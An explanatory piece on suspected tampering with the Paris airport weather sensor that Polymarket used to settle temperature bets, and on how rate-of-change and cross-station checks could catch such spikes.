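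The prediction market Polymarket settled bets on the day's highest temperature using the weather sensor that serves air traffic at Charles de Gaulle airport near Paris. According to The Straits Times' *France probes weather data glitch after surge in Polymarket bets*, the temperature jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes on the evening of 15 April, while the humidity fell abruptly. A similar jump had occurred on 6 April. Both spikes became the day's highest reading. Bets on the two days totalled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount.

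*France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports winnings of $14,000 on the first day and $20,000 on the second. The national weather service, Météo-France, inspected the station and filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. The abnormal readings, payouts and complaint are documented, but in late April nobody had confirmed what caused the readings or who was responsible. The popular theory that someone used a battery-powered hairdryer was speculation from a weather forum.

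If the suspicion is right, the attacker changed the measurement that decides which forecast was correct, rather than misleading a forecaster. A trading agent that had bet on 18°C would have lost, even though it was right about the weather. The same spike would have much less effect on a model that learns from daily averages. Even a rise of 5°C for 12 minutes increases the 24-hour average by only about 0.04°C, whereas the daily maximum can depend on one reading.

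The case also suggests which checks would have worked. A limit on how fast the temperature can change might have caught the jump. So might a comparison with other stations, since Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026) reports that no neighbouring station recorded one. A range check wouldn't have helped, because 22°C is an ordinary temperature for Paris in April. Members of a French weather association did flag both spikes, and one meteorologist saw the manipulation quickly because his company certifies insurance policies that pay out on readings from the same station.

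Despite their warnings, Polymarket didn't reverse the payouts or make a public announcement, Ta Nea reports. On 19 April, it began to settle bets on Paris temperatures with readings from Le Bourget airport instead, so the bets still depended on a single source.
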